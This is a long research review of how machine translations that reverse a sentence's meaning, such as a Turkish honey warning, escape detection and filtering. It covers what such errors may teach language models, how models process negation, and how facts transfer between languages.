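None of these methods checks whether a translation is correct. Suppose a Turkish page should say that honey is not safe for babies ("güvenli değildir"), but the software wrote that it is safe ("güvenlidir"). The error hardly changes the word frequencies in a long passage, and the false sentence is as natural as the true one. The false sentence would probably be unchanged after translation into English and back, and the page's address is the same either way.

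Even a detector that uses the source text may miss the error. Both of the Translationese-index's models should assign the false sentence a lower probability, but subtracting one score from the other would cancel most of the difference. The missing "not" might affect the internal NLLB numbers that García-Romero and colleagues' detector uses, but they trained it only to distinguish human translations from machine translations. Finding the error requires comparing the meaning of the source and the translation. A filter that only recognises machine translation would delete the correct Turkish warnings along with the false ones, and would keep a false one written by a human translator.

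## Do filters catch sentences whose meaning was reversed?

Most filters can't catch a reversed sentence because they examine a translated web page without comparing it to the original. When both versions are available, the standard tools mainly check whether the two sentences are about the same thing, so a warning about honey can pass even if the translation says the opposite. More careful detectors find most of the reversals that researchers plant in test data. They do much worse on errors that translation systems make, and nobody has a good estimate of how many natural reversals they find.

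### How programs find translated sentences

Developers can mine parallel text by searching huge collections in two languages for sentences that seem to be translations of each other. An encoder such as LASER turns each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The mining program compares two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

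A single cut-off for the cosine works badly, because some sentences have high cosines with almost everything. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018) therefore compares each pair with its neighbours:

margin(*x*, *y*) = cos(*x*, *y*) / [Σ cos(*x*, *z*)/2*k* + Σ cos(*y*, *z*)/2*k*]

The first sum covers the *k* sentences in the other language that are closest to *x*, and the second covers the *k* closest to *y*. A margin of 1.2 means the two sentences are 20% more similar to each other than they are, on average, to their nearest neighbours. The program keeps pairs whose margin is above a threshold. *WikiMatrix* (2019) applied this method to Wikipedia, and *CCMatrix* (2019) to the web text that Thompson and colleagues later analysed. Developers can also use the score to clean an existing collection, as in *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual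 Sentence Embeddings* (2019).

Encoders tend to place a sentence near its negation because their training rarely requires them to separate the two. Training pulls translations together and pushes other sentences away, but those other sentences are usually about something else, so an encoder can do well by matching subjects.

*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five encoders placed a correct Greek translation closer to its English source than a version with one error. Two translation experts made the incorrect versions by altering professional translations. The paper also tested COMETKiwi, a model that rates a translation against its source. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct version higher, where guessing would give 50%.

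| Planted error | Five encoders | Average gap in cosine | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different name | 93–99% | 0.019 to 0.113 | 99% |
| Negation | 90–95% | 0.015 to 0.067 | 99% |
| Antonym | 80–92% | 0.007 to 0.032 | 96% |
| Swapped roles, such as attacker and victim | 69–88% | 0.004 to 0.028 | 99% |
| Wrong pronoun or referent | 40–61% | 0.000 to 0.002 | 89% |

The encoders usually noticed a negation, but they were close to guessing on pronouns, which can attribute a confession to the wrong person.

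Even the negation figures overstate what a mining program could do, because the encoders had the correct translation to compare with. A program that finds only the reversed sentence has to compare its score with a threshold. For LaBSE, one of the five encoders, reversing the negation lowered the cosine by an average of 0.023. Suppose the correct Turkish honey warning has a cosine of 0.85 with the English, the reversed one has 0.83, and the neighbours average 0.70. Dividing each cosine by the neighbours' average gives margins of 1.21 and 1.19. Both would pass the threshold of 1.16 that *xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023) used for LaBSE.

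### A test with decoys

Chen and colleagues wanted a quick way to predict which encoder would mine the best parallel text. In the usual test, xSIM, an encoder matches about 1,000 sentences in one language with their English translations. Many encoders make no mistakes because few of the sentences resemble each other.

xSIM++ makes the test harder by adding altered copies of the English sentences. For the 997 sentences in one set, simple rules produced 37,745 copies with different names, 3,476 with different numbers and 1,868 with what the researchers call altered causality. The last group includes added or removed negations, antonyms ("in good shape" becomes "in bad shape") and stronger wording ("may" becomes "will"). An encoder makes an error if it matches a foreign sentence with one of these decoys or with an unrelated sentence.

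Chen and colleagues then used different encoders to mine text for ten languages with little parallel text, including Swahili and Faroese, and trained 110 translation systems on the mined text. For each pair of encoders, they checked whether the one with the lower error rate also produced the translation system with the higher BLEU score.

| Errors counted | Pairs of encoders ranked correctly |
|---|---|
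| xSIM (no decoys) | 35.5% |
| Altered causality only | 63.1% |
| Different names only | 65.5% |
| Different numbers only | 60.7% |
| All xSIM++ errors | 72.0% |

These figures measure how well each type of error predicts translation quality, not how often encoders select each type of decoy. They may also understate the importance of negation, since BLEU hardly changes when a translation omits "not".

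A good overall xSIM++ score is weak evidence that an encoder handles negation well. Altered causality makes up only 4% of the decoys, and the test doesn't separate negations from antonyms or stronger wording. All the decoys are in English, so the test can't show whether an encoder would detect a missing "-ma" in Turkish. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) includes a prompt for generating similar decoys with a language model, which might make it easier to extend the test to other languages.

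### Pairs that don't quite match

Many sentence pairs in parallel collections differ in meaning, though perhaps few of them are reversals. Vyas, Niu and Carpuat (2018), in *Identifying Semantic Divergences in Parallel Text without Annotations*, asked people who knew both languages whether paired English and French sentences conveyed the same information. By majority vote, 43.6% of pairs from film subtitles and 38.4% from Common Crawl did not. In one Common Crawl pair, the English question is about what "low in ash" means for food, while the French question is about the advantages of such food.

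*Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank* (Briakou and Carpuat, 2020) reports an even higher share in WikiMatrix. Of 1,039 English–French pairs, 24% were unrelated and 40% differed in some part of their meaning. These figures aren't translation error rates, because people often write Wikipedia articles on the same subject independently. The annotators marked whether information was added or changed but didn't count reversals.

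The usual margin threshold was almost useless for finding these differences. Set at 1.04 with the LASER encoder, it sorted 52% of the pairs correctly and rejected only 48% of those that differed. Briakou and Carpuat trained a detector that processes both sentences together. It sorted about 85% of the pairs correctly and caught 91% of those that differed.

To train the detector without human labels, they took pairs with high LASER scores and damaged them by deleting part of a sentence, replacing a phrase with an unrelated one, or replacing a word with a broader or narrower term. None of these methods was designed to reverse a sentence's meaning. They deleted only branches of the grammatical tree with more than one word, so they would not normally delete a "not" by itself. Some of the supposedly correct pairs could also have contained reversals, because a high LASER score doesn't rule them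 out. The detector may still detect a lost negation, but its 91% result is not evidence that it does.

### What mismatched pairs did to translation systems

Mismatched pairs slow the training of a translation system and can make its translations worse. Vyas and colleagues used their own detector to discard half of 28 million subtitle pairs. A system trained on the remaining half scored 47.2 BLEU on a test of conversation, compared with 46.3 for a system trained on all the pairs. It also needed 30% as many training steps to match the other system's final score during development.

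In *Beyond Noise* (2021), Briakou and Carpuat damaged increasing shares of a clean training set. The table shows the resulting BLEU scores for French-to-English translation.

| Type of damage | None | 10% of pairs | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced phrases | 30.9 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Deleted parts | 30.9 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 27.5 |
| Broader or narrower words | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 25.0 | 25.2 |

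Damaging a fifth of the pairs barely changed the scores, but systems trained entirely on damaged pairs were less confident and more often got stuck repeating a phrase. Natural mismatches had similar effects. A system trained on 750,000 pairs that the detector accepted scored 32.9, while one trained on 1.25 million pairs that passed the LASER threshold scored 31.8. Marking the mismatched words instead of discarding the pairs recovered most of the quality lost to natural mismatches.

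If reversals affect less than 1% of the pairs, as the earlier estimates suggest, they will probably have no visible effect on BLEU. They could still do harm, because a system could learn to drop certain negations while its average score stays the same. Neither experiment deliberately added reversals, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Looking for dangerous errors

In 2021, WMT's organisers introduced a more relevant task, which was to detect critical errors. These are translations whose change in meaning could harm someone's health, safety, finances or legal position, and one category covered reversed negation or sentiment. In the English–German data, which was translated Wikipedia comments, annotators found a critical error of some kind in about 28% of the training examples. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2025) notes that the released data doesn't label the categories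 consistently, so it can't be used to reliably estimate the share of reversals.

The organisers scored detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of errors caught, *FN* the number missed, *FP* the number of false alarms and *TN* the number of good translations left alone. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and random guessing scores about 0. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which describes a detector for errors in translated farm machinery manuals, reports that the best system for English to German scored 0.55. For comparison, if 280 of 1,000 translations contain a critical error, a detector that catches 182 of them and raises 98 false alarms has an MCC of 0.51.

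In 2022, WMT used planted errors instead, including changes of meaning, such as "rapidly growing" wages becoming "rapidly lower" wages. The English–German data had no changes of meaning of this kind. About 5.5% of the translations contained an error, so the organisers tested an ordinary quality scorer by flagging the 5.5% with the lowest scores. This found 16% of the errors in English–German and 12% in English–Portuguese. Random guessing would find 5.5%. A system trained on similar planted errors found 90% in both language pairs.

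The low figures don't necessarily contradict COMETKiwi's 99% on Greek negation, because the scorers, errors and tasks were all different. COMETKiwi compared two versions of one sentence, while the WMT scorer had to rank a damaged translation below thousands of unrelated ones. A translation can lose a "not" and still score higher than a clumsy but correct translation of a harder sentence. *INVAR-Agri* also cites a test in which a strong quality scorer missed antonyms and removed negations.

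### Language models as judges

A language model can compare a translation with its source and judge whether the meaning has changed. To test how well models do this, Chopra and colleagues built a set of 1,000 English–German pairs. They translated recent English text with DeepL, then had GPT-4o insert one error into each of 500 translations, reversing a negation or the sentiment in 100 of them. Other language-model checks and a manual check followed.

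In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026), the same researchers compared several judges on these pairs and on the older WMT data. The table shows the judges' MCC scores, which cover all types of error.

| Judge | WMT 2021, natural errors | WMT 2022, planted errors | Newer test, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
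| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after extra training | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The best score on the newer test was 0.97, from a majority vote of three GPT-4o answers, which corresponds to about 15 mistakes in 1,000 pairs. Even if every mistake was a missed reversal, GPT-4o would have detected more than 80 of the 100 reversals. GPT-4o had also inserted the errors, which could have made them easier for it to detect, but Llama did almost as well without that advantage.

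Results on natural errors are much weaker. Extra training on about 170,000 examples, mostly from WMT 2022, more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's score on the 2022 planted errors. Its score on natural errors rose only to 0.51, slightly below the best entry in the 2021 competition, although that entry was tested on a different part of the data. The judges may have learned to recognise how researchers plant errors. Planted errors also tend to be obvious changes to otherwise good translations, while natural ones often occur in sentences that are already awkward.

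Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be annotation errors. Each WMT 2021 label is a majority vote of three annotators, and Chopra and colleagues found signs that the annotators used inconsistent criteria. Models newer than GPT-4o may also do better. But a score for all critical errors doesn't measure how many natural reversals a judge finds, because a judge could be good at spotting a missing "not" and still disagree with annotators about insults and names.

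Another approach tests for entailment, meaning that one sentence must be true if the other is. A correct translation and its source should entail each other, whereas a reversed translation contradicts its source. Vyas and colleagues tested an early version, a classifier that judged entailment from word matches and sentence lengths. It performed worst of their five methods on subtitles, and a translation system trained on the pairs it selected often left out parts of sentences. Those results are limited evidence about modern language models, which compare meaning much more directly.

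### When the developer has the original

A developer who translates a collection for training can check every sentence against its source. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a million translated sentences include 1,000 reversals, the earlier estimate for a newer system. A judge that catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other sentences would flag 850 reversals and about 20,000 other sentences. Only about one in 25 flagged sentences would be reversed, too few for human review to be efficient, but the developer could delete them all and lose about 2% of the text.

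If the judge did only as well as the detector in the MCC example, it would catch 65% of the reversals and flag 14% of the good translations. The developer would then delete about 136,000 sentences to remove 650 reversals.

Translating the flagged sentences again would avoid most of this loss. The developer could also produce several translations of each sentence from the start and keep the one with the highest quality score. Scorers are best at choosing between versions of the same sentence, but this method fails if every version has the same error. Idahl and colleagues' translated collection would be a good place to try it. Running a large judge on trillions of tokens would be expensive, so a developer might check only medical and legal pages.

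Searching for missing negation words would be much cheaper, but it would also flag many correct translations that express the negation in another way.

### When there is only a web page

A developer collecting ordinary web pages usually has no source text to compare a translation with. Even if a filter removes a bad pair from a parallel collection, the Turkish page can still enter the pretraining data by itself.

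The developer can sometimes recover the original. If the address of a Turkish page contains "/tr/", the same site may have an English version under "/en/". The Common Crawl pairs that Vyas and colleagues examined came from matching pages by the language codes in their addresses, then aligning their sentences. A judge could check the aligned sentences for reversals. This works only if the crawler saved both versions and the site hasn't changed one of them since. The developer also has to work out which version is the original, because a mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong.

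Without the original, a filter can only check whether the page makes sense. A language model might detect that an article titled "Foods to avoid in the first year" calls honey safe, or that the claim contradicts well-known medical advice. The developer could also compare the page with other Turkish pages about honey, though this would fail if most of them had copied the same error. Filtering out pages that contain false claims would also remove some accurate pages, such as an article that quotes a myth before correcting it.

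Filters that check claims against outside facts are least useful when the opposite claim is also plausible. If a patient writes that a small clinic treated her badly and the Turkish translation says it treated her well, the filter has no outside fact to compare the translation with.

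## What does a model learn from translated or contradictory text?

A model can learn much of a language's grammar and ordinary usage from machine-translated text, but no study appears to have checked whether it also learns the false statements in that text. The closest evidence comes from experiments that train models on documents that contradict each other. Small models slightly favour the correct version when the errors are random. When the errors follow a consistent rule, the models usually don't favour the correct version and tend to favour whichever version is more common. Reversed translations are probably more like consistent errors than random ones.

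### Pretraining on translated text

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested whether text translated from English could make up for a shortage of Indonesian and Tamil text. They translated the English with small, free systems that handled one sentence at a time, then trained models with 124 million to 774 million parameters on the output. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on native text. They also trained the translation-trained models further on a smaller amount of native text.

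Larger models trained only on translations were generally better at predicting native text, so they were doing more than memorising the quirks of translation software. The table shows how the 774-million-parameter models scored on tests in the two languages. In the grammar test, a model must give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. In the inference test, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

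| Test | Native text | Translated text | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Indonesian inference | 56.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Tamil inference | 43.4% | 43.6% | 45.6% |

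Translated text was clearly worse than native text for grammar and for recognising toxic comments, which takes some cultural knowledge. It was about as good or better for sentiment and inference. The Tamil results are surprising because the translations were probably poor. The Tamil translation system had a BLEU score of only 4.6, compared with 38.7 for the Indonesian one. BLEU scores tend to be lower for languages like Tamil, which express a lot of grammar within each word, but 4.6 is still low enough to suggest many errors.

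The comparison may have favoured the translation-trained models, because every model received extra training on task examples that the same systems had translated. But a model can also learn which words belong together from a sentence that misrepresents its source, such as "Honey is safe for babies", because the sentence is still good English.

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, worked in the other direction, training 125-million-parameter English models on text that a language model had translated from 24 languages. The main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better:

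perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token *i* | earlier tokens))

A model trained on a gigabyte of native English had a perplexity of 15.3 on native web text, meaning it was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Models trained on a gigabyte of translations had perplexities of 21 to 26. The native model had an advantage because its training text came from the same collection as the test text. On Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, the gap was smaller (12.7 against about 14 to 16).

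The translation-trained models were also worse at grammar, choosing the grammatical sentence 69% to 74% of the time, compared with about 75% for the native model. Their grammar was better when the source language was closer to English in sentence structure. Models trained on more accurate translations predicted native text better, but translation accuracy had little relation to their grammar scores.

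Neither study tested whether the models had learned reversed facts. Both tested negation a little, through words such as "ever" that usually need a negative. For example, "Nobody has ever complained" is grammatical, but "Everybody has ever complained" is not. These items test grammar, so a model could get them all right and still have learned that honey is safe for babies. Velasco and Roque's test had only 20 such items in Indonesian and 10 in Tamil, and the Tamil scores varied widely with model size. At one size, the model trained on native text scored 100% and the one trained on translated text 60%. At another, the native-text model scored 50% and the translated-text model 100%. In Kunz's larger test, the native-text model scored 62%, the model trained on translations from Indonesian 69% and the one trained on translations from Maltese 53%.

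The other measures would probably miss reversals too. By a rough estimate, an older system translating a whole collection would reverse 5,000 sentences per million, but even that would barely change the frequencies of words and phrases. After translation, Velasco and Roque discarded any document in which a sentence had become more than twice as long as its source. This filter would probably miss a lost "not", which usually makes the sentence shorter.

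### When every problem has a right and a wrong answer

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the effect of contradictions directly by training small models from scratch on maths. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. Both versions had the same style and were equally common, so neither style nor frequency indicated which was correct.

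In one collection, each wrong solution contained a random error. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. Krestnikov expected the random errors to be harder to learn, because a model has to memorise them one by one, whereas it can learn a rule once and apply it to every problem of that type.

Comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer can be a misleading way to measure a model's preference when a problem has many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten wrong ones. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any single wrong answer, but only because the model can't predict which error will appear. It has no overall preference for being right.

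Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ)]

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data will score 50% however many wrong answers there are. The table compares this measure with two simpler ones. The first counts only the wrong answer that appeared in the training data. The second is the percentage of problems on which the correct answer had a higher average probability per token than that wrong answer.

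| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: share against one wrong answer | Random errors: comparisons won | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answers. This is a real but modest preference, and the simpler measures exaggerate it three- to fourfold. Small models scatter probability over answers that never occurred in training, which lowers the correct answers' share even when the models are trained only on correct solutions, so their low shares don't show that they preferred incorrect answers.

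Another experiment shows that single comparisons can be badly misleading. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, choosing between them at random, the smallest model's success rate in single comparisons jumped from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The false answers were no less probable in total, but each now had about half the probability. An earlier version of the paper presented the jump as evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. Krestnikov withdrew that argument and now treats compression only as a motivation for the experiments.

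### Errors that follow a rule

The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the correct answer's share was 49.3% for the 86-million-parameter model. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave much the same result.

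Krestnikov also tried this on paragraphs from English Wikipedia, altering half of them. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Training apparently gave them no preference for true paragraphs over consistently altered ones.

The one exception was a false rule that added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time. Because of this result, it would be wrong to conclude that models never resist a consistent error, though Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it.

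The model usually preferred solutions that followed a consistent false rule, even when they were only a small majority of the training solutions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Random errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 20% of the probability, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

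Krestnikov then varied how predictable the wrong answers were. In the most predictable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts to add to the correct answer. A model that learned this rule could predict the exact wrong answer for each problem. Other versions used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, or a calculation that none of the models learned. The table gives results for models with 474 million parameters on problems they had not seen in training.

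| How the training data selected the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation that the models failed to learn | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| By one last digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer went from a small advantage to a small disadvantage as the errors became easier to predict. It still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the last digit selected, so the model didn't prefer that wrong answer. The lower share might also mean that the model was less sure of its arithmetic, and Krestnikov couldn't separate the two explanations. The models were small and trained on formal maths, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

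### Style and source

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies for them in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. The two sets contradicted each other on details such as birth dates and universities. The researchers then continued training Llama 2, an already trained model with 7 billion parameters, on equal amounts of both sets. They checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

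| Preferred text | Other text | Facts on which the model favoured the preferred text |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |

Splitting can't explain these preferences, because each style supplied exactly one version of each fact. The model also favoured newspapers when the test sentences read like a novel, so it wasn't just matching the style of the question. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, had similar preferences for newspapers over social media and for correct spelling. The preference for newspapers grew with model size. These preferences varied a lot between types of fact, however. The correctly spelled version was favoured for 74.5% of birth dates but only 48.1% of university subjects.

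Li and colleagues suspect that models learn to favour the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that published conflicting biographies of the same people. For some people, they added neutral biographies that mostly supported the first group, for example nine for every one that supported the second. For the other people, the model saw just one biography from each group. After training, the model tended to favour the first group's version for this second set of people too, although no other document supported it. When the neutral biographies supported the two groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

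A model that prefers one of two contradictory versions can still retain the other. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about a university or employer. They then examined what each model would predict if its calculation stopped at a given layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence grew steadily until about layer 40. After that, it fell in the model trained on both versions but kept rising in a comparison model trained without the contradictions. The other three models they tested had the same pattern.

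Copying the output of a late attention layer from the comparison model into the conflicted one changed GPT-2 XL's answer in about a fifth of cases. This worked much less often for conflicts about real people and events, where a model may already have learned related facts. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate parts of the network may store the competing versions. If so, a small change in the question could bring out the other answer.

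### What this suggests about reversed translations

No one appears to have trained a model on reversed translations and tested what it learned, so applying these results to polarity flips is an inference. Unlike most translation errors, a flip has only one possible result. Software can change the age in a honey warning to one month, ten years or eleven years, and pages with different errors contradict each other as well as the correct pages. A warning that honey is not safe has only one simple reversal, so every page with a flip makes the same false claim.

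This makes flips more like Krestnikov's consistent rule than like the random errors, although a flip that affects scattered pages unpredictably resembles both. Frequency would then matter most. Occasional reversals of the Turkish honey warning would leave the correct version far more common, but a system that reversed the same stock sentence on every page could put the false version in the majority. In Krestnikov's experiments, a 60% majority was enough for the model to prefer a consistent error.

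Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model might discount clumsy translations, so a page full of odd spellings would influence it less than a well-written one. This would protect least against errors from newer translation systems, which rarely produce clumsy text. A health organisation's page also tends to keep its formal style in translation, so a reversed warning there could influence the model more than a correct one in a parents' chat forum.

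A model could use a page's language to predict which version will appear. Krestnikov's last digit predicted the form of the wrong answer but not whether the right or wrong version would come next, so Li and colleagues' newspaper names are a closer comparison. If English pages describe honey as unsafe and most Turkish pages describe it as safe, a model can predict both sets of pages well by learning to answer "unsafe" in English and "safe" in Turkish. But the newspaper experiment used only one language, and the result across languages would also depend on how readily facts learned in one language transfer to another.

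If fewer than one translated sentence in a hundred has its meaning reversed, a model has little reason to discount all text that reads like a translation. Kunz found that models trained on translations from one language were better at predicting translations from languages with similar sentence structure, so the source language leaves a pattern that a model might use to identify and discount translations. But Li and colleagues' model learned to discount a newspaper when it usually disagreed with other documents, and translations usually agree with them.

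### How firmly a single "not" registers

All this assumes that a model treats "safe" and "not safe" as different claims. Tests of negation cast some doubt on that. Yoon, Lim and colleagues inserted a negation into questions that models had already answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, 2026). Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model should name somewhere other than Madrid. The questions covered facts, logic and, for models that accept images, pictures. The table shows how often each model repeated its original answer.

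| Model | Repeated its original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues found that the "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that promote an alternative the model often gives, such as "Paris". When the support for "Madrid" is strong, the weakening isn't enough to change the answer. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, one component's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself.

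People seldom ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, though, and some would assume the "not" was a typing error. A high failure rate on such questions doesn't mean that the same models misread half of all negated statements.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used more natural prompts and measured separately whether a negation shifted a model's probabilities and whether the right ending came out more likely. They gave six models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each with one right and one wrong ending. The models gave the right ending the higher probability in 92% to 97% of sentences without a negation but only 45% to 58% of those with one. Adding the negation moved the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough to make the right ending more likely than the wrong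 one.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the failures to late layers that promote words associated with the topic, so "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely with or without a "not" before it. This harmful behavior appeared during pretraining. When they prevented those layers from drawing on most of the earlier words, accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%.

Models do much better when they only have to judge a statement. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models judged negated statements about geography perfectly after pretraining alone. Some other models got them wrong at that stage, even though their internal numbers differed between true and false statements, and later training largely corrected their answers. Most models therefore seem to have the information carried by a "not", but they don't always use it.

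These tests changed the prompts given to trained models, whereas a flip changes the training data, so none of them measured what models learn from negated text. If a model partly ignores "not" during training, even a correct warning might strengthen the association between honey, babies and safety. A reversed warning would then add less harm than it seems to, because the correct one would have done some of the same harm.

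But pretraining also teaches a model to predict the negation. The correct Turkish warning contains "güvenli değildir" ("is not safe"), and the reversed one contains "güvenlidir" ("is safe"). A model that handles "değildir" badly in an unusual question can still learn how often that word follows "güvenli" on pages about honey and babies.

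## Does a fact learned in one language reach the others?

Facts learned in one language often don't transfer easily to others. In the most controlled experiment so far, one exposure to a fact in a foreign language helped a model only about 1% to 6% as much as one exposure in the language of the question. That experiment used fairly small models, and the leading commercial models seem to transfer well-known facts much better. The better known a fact is, therefore, the more likely correct English pages are to counteract a reversed translation of it.

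### Separate or shared storage

A model might store a fact once, in a form it can use in any language, or store a separate copy for each language. Storage must be at least partly shared for correct English pages to outweigh a Turkish mistranslation that reverses the fact.

The evidence is mixed. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu and Eickhoff, 2025) traced how models answer factual questions in different languages and found that they tended to recall the fact with the same internal mechanism they use in English, then translate the answer. Errors occurred when a question didn't engage that mechanism strongly enough or when the model mistranslated the answer. Correcting both problems by adjusting the model's internal numbers raised accuracy by over 35% in the weakest language. However, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) found that small models at first learn almost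 entirely separate versions of the same concept for each language.

Nguyen and colleagues found that models represent negation in a largely shared form across languages, but this doesn't settle whether facts transfer between them. A model that represents "not" the same way in English and Turkish can still learn from English text that honey is not safe for babies and fail to apply that fact in Turkish.

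### Invented facts in two languages

Transfer is hard to measure with real facts because nobody knows exactly how often a model saw them in each language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". They used a language model to restate each fact in 200 to 300 short texts per language, in the style of blog posts, news items and advertisements. They also spelled the invented names in each language's own script, so a model couldn't match a fact across languages by the name alone.

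The researchers trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic web text and mixed in the invented facts. They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. For example, each fact in one group appeared about 1,000 times in English and never in Arabic. The models then answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language.

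For each language A, the researchers fitted a linear regression to the results:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B + ε

N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in the two languages, α is a constant and ε is the error. β_A is the accuracy gained from one exposure in the same language as the question, and β_B is the gain from one exposure in the other language. The equivalence score is their ratio:

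score (B → A) = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means a foreign exposure is as useful as a native one, and 0% means it is useless. The score is a ratio, so it doesn't rise just because a model learns all facts faster.

In a model with 360 million parameters, 100 exposures in English raised accuracy on English questions by about 4.9 percentage points, according to the fitted line. A hundred exposures in Arabic raised it by only 0.03 points, which gives a score of 0.64%. The average score across both directions was 0.9%, compared with 1.9% for a model of the same size trained on English and Russian and 5.9% for an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters.

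These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and each score comes from a single training run. A straight line also fits the data poorly, because accuracy rises quickly over the first 300 exposures and levels off at around 1,000. Gaber and colleagues therefore tried a curve as well:

accuracy in A = *a* × log(N_A + *w*N_B + 1) + *b*

Here *w* is the number of native exposures that one foreign exposure is worth. It was 0.15% for the smaller English–Arabic model and 0.09% for the larger one, so the larger model's apparent advantage disappeared. The researchers prefer the straight line because *a*, *b* and *w* can partly compensate for one another, which makes *w* hard to estimate precisely. By either method, very little of what the models learned in one language helped in the other.

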